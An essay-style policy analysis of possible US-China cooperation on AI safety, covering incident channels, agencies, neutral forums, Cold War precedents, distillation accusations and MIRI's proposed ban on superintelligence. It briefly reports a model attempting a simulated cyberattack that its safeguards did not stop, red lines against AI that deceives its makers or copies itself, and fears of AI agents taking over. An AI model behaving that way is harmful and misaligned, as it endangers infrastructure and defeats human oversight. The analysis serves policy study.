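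RAND raises the harder problem that safety measures may encourage risk-taking, just as "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage a driver to go faster. During the Cold War the United States shared permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It withheld them from Pakistan, partly because American policymakers feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

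The same effect could undo the gain in Sheehan's example. Suppose "25 percent safer" means that a model is 25 percent less likely to fail badly each time someone gives it a dangerous task. If its owners use it for 40 percent more such tasks, the expected number of failures is 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 times what it was before. The gain disappears once dangerous use grows by a third, even if the technique adds nothing to the model's abilities. A government applying the rule would therefore have to estimate how its rival will use the safer model, as well as how capable the model will become.

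RAND prefers exchanges of experience in risk management and incident reporting, which would reveal fewer technical secrets, though it concedes that some of these could have the same effect. It answers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most safety techniques anyway by arguing that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

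Sheehan opposes loosening US chip export controls in exchange for China doing more on safety. Safety problems keep changing, and he doubts that a government will work hard on them if the work is only a half-hearted concession to a foreign power. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away. Singer also rejects "chips for safety".

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) apply the rule to both sides. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They would also stop Washington from using the talks to press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify. This would address a suspicion in Beijing. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a social media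 account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

The separation makes talks less attractive to Beijing, because it removes the subject that the Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss in Geneva in 2024. Beijing would have to send good experts to talks that offer it neither chips nor models. It will do so only if it worries about AI for its own reasons, and there is some evidence that it does. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 large language models for seven kinds of extreme risk, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his own company's.

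The Shenzhen summit in November was an early test. Despite Washington's new chip rules, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. Neither article shows what the presidents said about chips in private.

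### Regular contact between technical officials

Sheehan describes a purpose for the talks, while MacCarthy and Schonander describe how to run them. They want technical experts from the main government agencies to meet often and update each other on their work, and perhaps to promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happens. The experts would start with a short list of risks:

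- help with cyberattacks
- help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- errors, such as defective code, that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure

For each risk, the two sides would compare ways to test models before release and ways to reduce the danger. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for what it learned.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims premature. They would discuss red lines only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust.

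This is in tension with Sheehan's claim that trust is unnecessary. An American expert can learn from a Chinese testing method without trusting the person explaining it, because the expert can try it independently. A red line, such as a promise not to release certain models, is different because its value depends on the other side keeping it. Sheehan's claim therefore holds for exchanging methods, but a red line would need either some trust or some means of verification.

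For the near term, MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already had its own reasons for wanting humans to control the decision to use these weapons, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. But if both would have followed that policy anyway, such a statement may change little.

### Agencies that know and agencies that decide

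Regular meetings require officials who understand the models and can act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis, argues that neither government has combined this expertise with the authority to act. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap" and divides the work of governing advanced AI into five functions that different bodies perform.

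| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), nuclear weapons laboratories | research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Lab |
| National security | National Security Agency, cyber agencies | ministries of state security and public security |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | planning commission, industry ministry |
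| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | foreign ministry |
| Political decisions | president and White House | Xi and the top party leadership |

CAISI has the US government's largest pool of experts in testing advanced models, but it cannot block a release, and companies submit their models voluntarily. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. The Chinese foreign ministry can negotiate but has no power over the agencies that run domestic AI policy.

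Asia Society accepts that mistrust remains fundamental, but argues that weak and divided agencies may be the more immediate obstacle, because they can defeat an agreement even when both leaders want it. With such agencies, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel, not a process". Asia Society therefore asks both governments to build agencies that can test models, define danger thresholds and get decisions carried out. It expects the wider arrangement to take at least one to two years, beginning with narrow measures on risks both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse.

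Accounts differ on why the Geneva talks failed. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the technical experts the Americans sent and the foreign policy officials the Chinese sent. Asia Society says that generalists ran the channel on both sides, and that this was the main reason it did not survive the change of American administration. Sullivan's account suggests a simpler cause, the incoming Trump team's lack of interest.

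A stronger agency might have kept the contact going, but expertise has not protected CAISI from politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. Stronger agencies would help leaders who want the talks to work, but they could not replace political support for the talks.

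### Whether this needs a neutral body

Sheehan relies on the official dialogue, with Track 2 meetings for less sensitive subjects. None of this needs a neutral host. Experts can compare testing methods in Washington or Beijing, provided both governments let them travel and speak freely.

A third party could be more useful when relations are bad. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could use its AI Security Institute to keep talking to both sides then. But in July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Beijing might reasonably see the institute as an American partner.

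The case for a neutral body is stronger when one side wants to check the other's models. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access to a system essential for assessing its safety, while Washington easily reads requests for access as attempts to obtain American technology. An evaluator that both sides accepted could test a model and share the results without handing the model over. Sheehan does not propose such an evaluator, and his approach leaves the dispute over access unresolved.

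### Telling serious work from a rehearsed account

A government could prepare its experts to describe an excellent testing programme that its developers rarely use. Regular contact makes this harder, but each side also learns from it what a good answer sounds like. As the two countries share more methods, a fluent description of those methods becomes weaker evidence that developers use them.

Testing the rival's models avoids this problem. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. The testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, which is better evidence about them than any official's description could be. However, the assessment was preliminary, covered only cyber abilities, and can't show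 whether Moonshot had run similar tests itself and released the model anyway.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, calls for the United States to test Chinese models regularly and publish the results. The author says that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor document them extensively. This is too sweeping, at least on publication, because five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times. The author also wants to weaken China's AI developers, so Beijing would have reason to see such tests as a way to do that.

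Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. Most Chinese models are open, while the strongest American ones are closed, and MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that Washington was limiting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. China therefore has to rely more on what Americans say. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. The Chinese officials could compare that briefing with Hugging Face's own disclosure of the attack.

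### Where self-interest falls short

Sheehan says that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. He doesn't say what should trigger the change.

The weak point of working in parallel is probably delay. A government has good reason to test for models that could attack its own banks, whatever its rival does, but much less reason to hold back a valuable model for months if it expects the rival to carry on. In September 2026 Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If safety comes to require a slower pace, each side's decision will depend on the other's, and parallel action will no longer be enough.

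The Center for American Progress agrees with Sheehan that the two sides can talk seriously without trusting each other, but it wants them to start discussing a slowdown now. It asks them to define which threats would justify one and to set up a working group on the question. It also takes the parallel approach further than Sheehan by proposing that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It sees possible benefits for the United States in publishing even if China does not, because safer Chinese models would also make Americans safer.

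Starting modestly may help even if stronger measures prove necessary. According to RAND, earlier contact between experts helped Washington and Moscow cooperate on nuclear locks, while the lack of it impeded similar cooperation with China. But such relationships take years to form, and the governments may need them sooner.

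## The case against

Even the modest exchanges Sheehan proposes have opponents from groups with little else in common. American critics think contact would help China catch up, while Chinese critics think the United States uses safety to hold their country back. Some of the people most afraid of advanced AI think meetings and voluntary reports do almost nothing to stop it and may delay measures that would.

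### Contact could help China catch up

The country that is ahead has more to lose from openness. Critics of contact have their best evidence in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of sending American models millions of requests since late 2024 and training their own models on the answers. They said this practice, called distillation, was the core of the companies' development strategy.

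The companies allegedly tried to avoid detection by buying access through a grey market of resellers, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and using software that switched routes whenever an American company blocked one. They also tried to extract the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In April the White House had not accused the Chinese government of endorsing such copying, but the agencies now said the government probably knew about it. They also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen China's armed forces and its cyberattacks, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

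China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Some of their dates are wrong. For example, they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until that August. The error makes the wider charge easier for Beijing to dismiss but doesn't refute it.

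Critics can argue that if Chinese companies could extract this much from a guarded commercial service, they would learn even more from the engineers who built it. Anyone who hears how testers broke a safeguard also learns how to break it. The agencies have also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. An American company could therefore be feeding misleading answers to a Chinese developer while its safety staff met that developer's staff to compare test results.

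American critics also fear losing time to China. Amodei of Anthropic wants AI development to slow, but wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Anthropic had argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The American lead may be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, two extra months of testing that China did not match would use up a third of the lead.

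President Trump has gone further than Amodei, calling efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, WYSO reported. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, suspects that Beijing is more interested in the most advanced AI than it claims. The Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Chinese negotiators win concessions by saying their country is behind. Washington now believes that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and Obama-era cybersecurity deals put American companies at a disadvantage.

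Supporters of these exchanges can reply that the copying the agencies describe relied on access to the models themselves, which the companies could get without attending a safety meeting or reading an accident report. Boycotting conferences would not stop American developers from losing data this way. Better detection of suspicious accounts, which the agencies also recommend, would do more.

An incident channel would also carry little that a competitor could use. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. To warn of such an attack, American officials would have to describe it, but not how the developer trained the model. The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to detailed exchanges on safeguards. Paul Triolo, the industry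 analyst, thinks even an incident channel will last only if the governments protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

How much time a developer loses also depends on the measure. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, starting from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This rough figure covers domestic rules, not a unilateral pause. Meetings and accident reports should slow a developer even less, since they don't oblige it to delay anything. The two months lost in the example above would come from an agreement to slow down, which confidence-building measures don't include.

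Fear of a Chinese lead doesn't rule out contact either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and that democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can. He wants to keep the American lead, but he accepts that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

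### Safety could be a pretext for containment

American appeals for cooperation on safety tend to come with restrictions on China. In his essay, for example, Amodei asks for a global slowdown and also for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society, told WYSO that this raises an obvious question in Beijing about what cooperation would look like if Washington also restricts China's computing power. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial said Amodei's real aims were to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the global governance of AI, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

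Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account that warned of containment before the September talks, is linked to the state broadcaster, CCTV. Washington has justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and The Korea Times says that Chinese officials fear it will use AI safety in the same way. Xi Jinping expressed the same worry in July 2026, when he said that the world must keep AI under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others.

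A safety rule can hold back the weaker side even if it applies equally to both. If every developer had to run compute-intensive tests before a release, companies with fewer chips would spend a larger share of their computing power on testing. A rule against releasing powerful models openly would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, because they release most of their models that way. Chinese officials therefore have reason to be wary even of American proposals that look balanced.

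Jake Sullivan's remark that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap fits this reasoning. But he told the Los Angeles Times that the response in Geneva was also cool because Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. In further talks, evidence of accidents may persuade officials who consider the danger remote, but it will do little to reassure those who suspect that the Americans are exaggerating the danger to win an advantage.

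By September 2026 some Chinese leaders took the danger seriously. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find large numbers of software vulnerabilities, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. But he described this mostly as a threat from hostile foreigners. An official who sees AI that way may want stronger defences more than shared records.

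The distrust extends to engineers. In a blog post that spread widely in China that month, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. He compared Anthropic's controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler's getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers in China's online technology communities overwhelmingly supported him, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Supporters of unofficial talks count on experts getting along better than their governments do. The post and its comments are some evidence against this, though they can't show what Chinese engineers in general believe.

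Suspicion of containment is a good reason to oppose chip controls or one-sided limits on open models, but a weaker reason to oppose accident reporting that applies to both countries. American models caused the best-known incidents of 2026, so at first Beijing might well receive more warnings than it gave. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party needs such warnings to protect its rule. The center says the party probably believes it has Chinese developers under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors.

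Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, made a similar point about the proposed alert system in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). He said the two governments would not have to trust each other first because the system rests on their shared vulnerability. In the first stage of a crisis, agreed contacts and incident categories would help them establish what had happened.

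Chinese state media have also set terms for talks, which suggests Beijing has not ruled them out. In a late August post, CCTV called for distinguishing genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also asked the United States to show that its rules bind its own companies, with published procedures and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second demand, since it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open models alone. But the administration has kept its framework for these decisions secret, so Chinese officials can't check how strictly it is applied.

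Even an honest Chinese company would take a risk by reporting an accident. American agencies have publicly named six Chinese developers, and a hostile official could cite an admitted failure as grounds for further restrictions. The two governments could agree not to use reports in this way, but a later administration might break the agreement.

### Voluntary measures could stand in for real limits

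The MIRI researchers instead fear that developers are on course to build artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to make it safe. They think this could end in human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations.

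| What the agreement would limit | How the parties would check |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ operations (banned) and between 10²² and 10²⁴ (only with approval and monitoring) | inspectors with access to chips in monitored data centres |
| Groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres | chip supply records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections on demand and whistleblowers |
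| Research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence |

The proposed ceiling on training is low. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in early 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another with that much computation.

The ban on research follows from the limit on training, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking anyone. The MIRI researchers also point to sudden advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which by itself cut the operations needed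 by a factor of about seven.

The two powers would run the agreement through an executive council and could later admit other states. Members would enforce it with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and with limited military strikes as a last resort. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. The paper acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead under the plan and that inspections might expose sensitive information, so the plan would not calm the American critics.

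The MIRI researchers reject voluntary arrangements because they expect neither side to trust them. If countries could choose which chips to have monitored, some would refuse to take part. Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors also need to know where chips are before they can check how their owners use them.

That argument is about chips, but it applies at least as well to safety reports. Chips are physical objects that draw electricity and come from a small number of suppliers, whereas an accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside. A reader of a voluntary ledger would know about the failures that developers chose to report and could only guess at the rest. Even if two developers reported every accident faithfully, they could still go ahead with a dangerous training run and build something that neither could control.

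Leaders who have announced a hotline may also feel less pressure to accept limits. According to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress, American officials suggested before the September talks that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center considers this inadequate after the summer's incidents. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement had raised the same concern in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

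**The reply.** The political will for the MIRI agreement doesn't yet exist, as MIRI concedes, so rejecting smaller steps would not bring it into force. MIRI also recommends AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the measures that governments could take now. An appendix to its proposal describes a hypothetical route to the full agreement that begins with the two countries exchanging confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and giving notice of large training runs. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but not its code or trained parameters.

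The Cold War offers some support for this gradual route, since the states that promised at Helsinki to give notice of military exercises later accepted inspections at Stockholm, but that took eleven years. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet. If he is even roughly right, voluntary measures would have to lead to checks far faster than they did in Europe.

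Developers could also accept checks without waiting for a treaty. The first step of Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators lasting access to an AI company, similar to that of employees, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this, following a practice that bank supervisors sometimes use. An evaluator inside the company could notice an accident that management left out of a report. But the evaluator Amodei suggests, METR, is American, so Chinese officials might want someone they chose to confirm its findings.

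### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk an American lead is worth. Much of it is about how rivals behave when they meet, report on safety and quarrel, and four questions matter most.

1. Does neutral ground help rivals talk? Supporters expect researchers to speak more frankly where neither government is the host. An American critic would reply that secrets leak in Geneva as easily as in Beijing, and a Chinese critic that a change of city does nothing about export controls.

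2. Do rivals report honestly when the truth embarrasses them? Supporters think that a lasting record and regular questioning make lies risky, while the MIRI researchers expect each side to assume that the other is hiding something. Governments also have to learn of accidents before they can report them. Triolo told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring the main AI companies to disclose serious incidents.

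3. Can developers keep safety work separate from work that makes models more powerful? American critics doubt it, and fear that a shared test or safeguard will help a competitor. The Center for American Progress thinks that better methods of controlling AI give no country a lasting competitive advantage. Safety-only compute depends most heavily on the answer, because its users would need some way to show that they were not training stronger models.

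4. Do such measures survive a crisis? In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok recall. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that an AI alert system is well within both countries' reach, but that he is unsure whether they would use it effectively.

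## Does a neutral place help rivals talk?

Diplomats and researchers use "neutral" to describe three properties of a meeting: its territory, the host's power over the agenda and guest list, and its source of funding. A meeting can be neutral in one of these ways but not the others. Meetings on neutral territory have not always achieved more. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on their most specific warning about AI at a meeting in Beijing, while American and Chinese government officials made almost no progress in Geneva.

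The location of talks matters mainly because the host country decides who gets a visa, though its police and intelligence services also operate there. The United Nations belongs to all its member states, but its headquarters is in New York and most foreigners need an American visa to reach it. In November 1988 the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva the next month so that he could speak.

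Whom the host invites can matter more than who can get a visa. In November 2023 the British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, although some British politicians objected. A Chinese vice-minister attended, and China and the United States both endorsed the summit's declaration on AI risks. On the second day Britain excluded China from a smaller meeting of governments and companies, held to agree on testing new models.

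Funders can steer a forum towards the subjects they care about and can severely weaken it by withdrawing their money. They also affect its reputation, because opponents of a meeting often first ask who paid for it.

### Four Cold War forums

The United States and the Soviet Union met in forums that combined these properties in different ways.

| Forum | Place | Who set the agenda and membership | Who paid |
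|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash conferences, from 1957 | first in Canada, later in many countries | a committee of scientists | at first Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Geneva | eight governments, four from each bloc | the governments |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), from 1972 | Laxenburg, near Vienna | a council of scientific bodies from East and West | the members, with equal and largest shares from the two superpowers |
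| Standing Consultative Commission, set up in 1972 | Geneva | the American and Soviet governments | the two governments |

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Canada was a founding member of NATO, so the venue was hardly neutral. The scientists came as individuals. However, the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. This made it harder to tell a Soviet scientist's own opinion from the official line, but it also meant that he could take a good argument back to people in power.

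One such argument came out of the 1962 conference in London, where three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake sensors, soon known as black boxes, that would record underground nuclear tests without foreign staff. That December Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered President Kennedy three sites for them on Soviet territory. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests.

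Historians disagree about how much influence Pugwash had beyond episodes like this one. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits conversations among scientists with helping to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The two countries limited such defences by treaty in 1972. But American scientists had made this case at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, and three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defence when he met President Johnson. The cost of the systems and doubts about whether they would work may have influenced Soviet leaders more than the scientists did.

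Eaton's money was a liability because he praised Soviet policy in public and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organisers soon looked for other funds. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published a report that treated the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan came to the first Pugwash meeting, but Chinese scientists stopped attending in the early 1960s, as Beijing fell out with Moscow. They stayed away until the 1980s, and a different host city would not have brought them back sooner.

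The 1958 Conference of Experts had a much narrower job. Scientists from the two blocs spent seven weeks that summer studying whether outsiders could detect a country's nuclear tests. They agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could pick up most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban. The talks opened in October, and the nuclear powers then stopped testing for almost three years.

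The finding did not last, because American underground tests that autumn showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The United States wanted to revise the report, but the Soviet Union suspected bad faith and refused. In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), Robert Gilpin criticised the idea that scientists could settle such a question on technical grounds alone, because deciding how much detection is enough is a political judgment. The other view is that there would have been no negotiation without the scientists' report.

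A second conference of experts, with most of the same governments, met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss preventing surprise attack. It broke up after less than six weeks without an agreed report. The Western experts had prepared technical studies of inspection, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss troop cuts and nuclear weapons in Germany. The summer conference had begun with a question that both sides accepted, but they never agreed on one in the autumn, and meeting in Switzerland did not lead them to one.

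IIASA was the most ambitious of these forums, a permanent institute where researchers from East and West worked in the same building. Its twelve founding members were academies of science and similar bodies rather than governments, which let East and West Germany both join. Howard Raiffa, an American, was the first director, and Jermen Gvishiani, a Soviet official, chaired the council. The founders kept the institute's work on subjects such as energy, water and pollution, and avoided weapons. European governments later used the institute's computer model of acid rain to negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions.

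In *The Power of Systems* (2016), Eglė Rindzevičiūtė argues that work of this kind changed how Soviet experts thought about governing. Critics in Washington thought Soviet visitors could use the place to learn Western computing methods and recruit spies. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration withdrew government funding, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave up its seat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the seat with private money. Austria's neutrality had not prevented the withdrawal, and the American link survived because members did not have to be governments.

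IIASA is an appealing model for joint work on AI safety, but its founders could avoid the subjects that divided the superpowers. AI safety researchers can only partly do this, because AI's civil and military uses overlap.

The United States and the Soviet Union used the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss suspected violations of their 1972 arms agreements. Small delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither government could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. In the 1970s the Americans asked about an air-defence radar that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing against ballistic missiles, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet side complained that large shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the Americans later altered the shelters.

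Robert Buchheim, a former American head of delegation, defended the commission in a 1985 appraisal with Dan Caldwell. The same year Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, compared it to the memory hole in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where officials drop inconvenient documents. Each had evidence for his view. Privacy let both governments correct a doubtful practice without admitting fault, but it achieved little over the large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. Soviet officials denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation only in 1989.

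### Scientists' meetings on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest AI equivalent to the Pugwash conferences. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one in October 2023.

| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | registration of the most capable models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
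| Beijing, March 2024 | "red lines": no AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks undue power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | joint preparation for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and international funds for safety research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | safety assurances before release, and red lines that outsiders can verify |

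The participants produced a more concrete list in Beijing than they had in the English countryside, although Beijing was one rival's territory and so a poor venue by the usual test. A co-host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation and a leading developer of advanced models. Guest and Williams (2024) report in *Topics for track IIs* that a few companies also signed, and they knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from Chinese company leaders than from American ones. A Chinese executive may well find it easier to sign such a statement at home, next to a state-backed institute, than abroad.

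The statements are not binding. Most of the people who signed them were already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments or the larger companies would accept.

In April 2025 the Singapore government hosted a wider group at a conference on AI safety research. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, many of whom were in the city for a large machine-learning meeting. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff from several government safety institutes. The resulting document, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts research into three groups: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It does not rank these by importance.

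Leaving the research topics unranked made agreement easier, because a company could endorse the whole list without committing to spend less on anything or changing its plans. The document provides a common vocabulary and shows that people from competing laboratories would attend, but it is weak evidence that they would disclose a failure or delay a model.

Unofficial talks can also help governments that are short of time. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials cannot spend 100 hours on one question and rely on outsiders who can. Governments can then use the results or deny any connection with them, he says. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress over seven years has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden gains. Both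 men have a stake in the dialogue, but if Hass is right, a single meeting is a poor test of any forum, and continuing to meet matters more than where the meetings are held.

### Why the Geneva talks of 2024 failed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 on neutral ground, in private and with both presidents' backing, but achieved little. Earlier accounts blamed the mismatch between the delegations, the lack of specialists or the next administration's indifference.

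Hass also blames poor preparation. He calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" and says nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork, so the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. These mismatched expectations fit the American complaint about export controls and are similar to those at the 1958 surprise-attack conference in the same city.

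Poor preparation and poor choice of delegates are compatible explanations, since governments that never agreed on an agenda would not have known whom to send. The lapse afterwards needs a separate explanation, since a badly run first meeting can still lead to a better second one.

### The United Nations and China's alternative

Neither rival controls the agenda at the United Nations, although both can veto a Security Council resolution. At its first debate on AI, the UN Security Council (2023) heard from two outside speakers, Jack Clark of the American company Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

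France tried to go further in September 2026, when it held the Security Council's presidency and called a high-level session for the 23rd. A source told Reuters that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers had been invited to make statements (*DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, The Straits Times). The source added that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend and that plans could change. On the day of the session, Zhang (2026) still expected DeepSeek and Moonshot to speak, in the Global Times article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

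Almost certainly, no Chinese company addressed the Security Council meeting. Xinhua, China's official news agency, named four invited speakers in its report: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that spoke.

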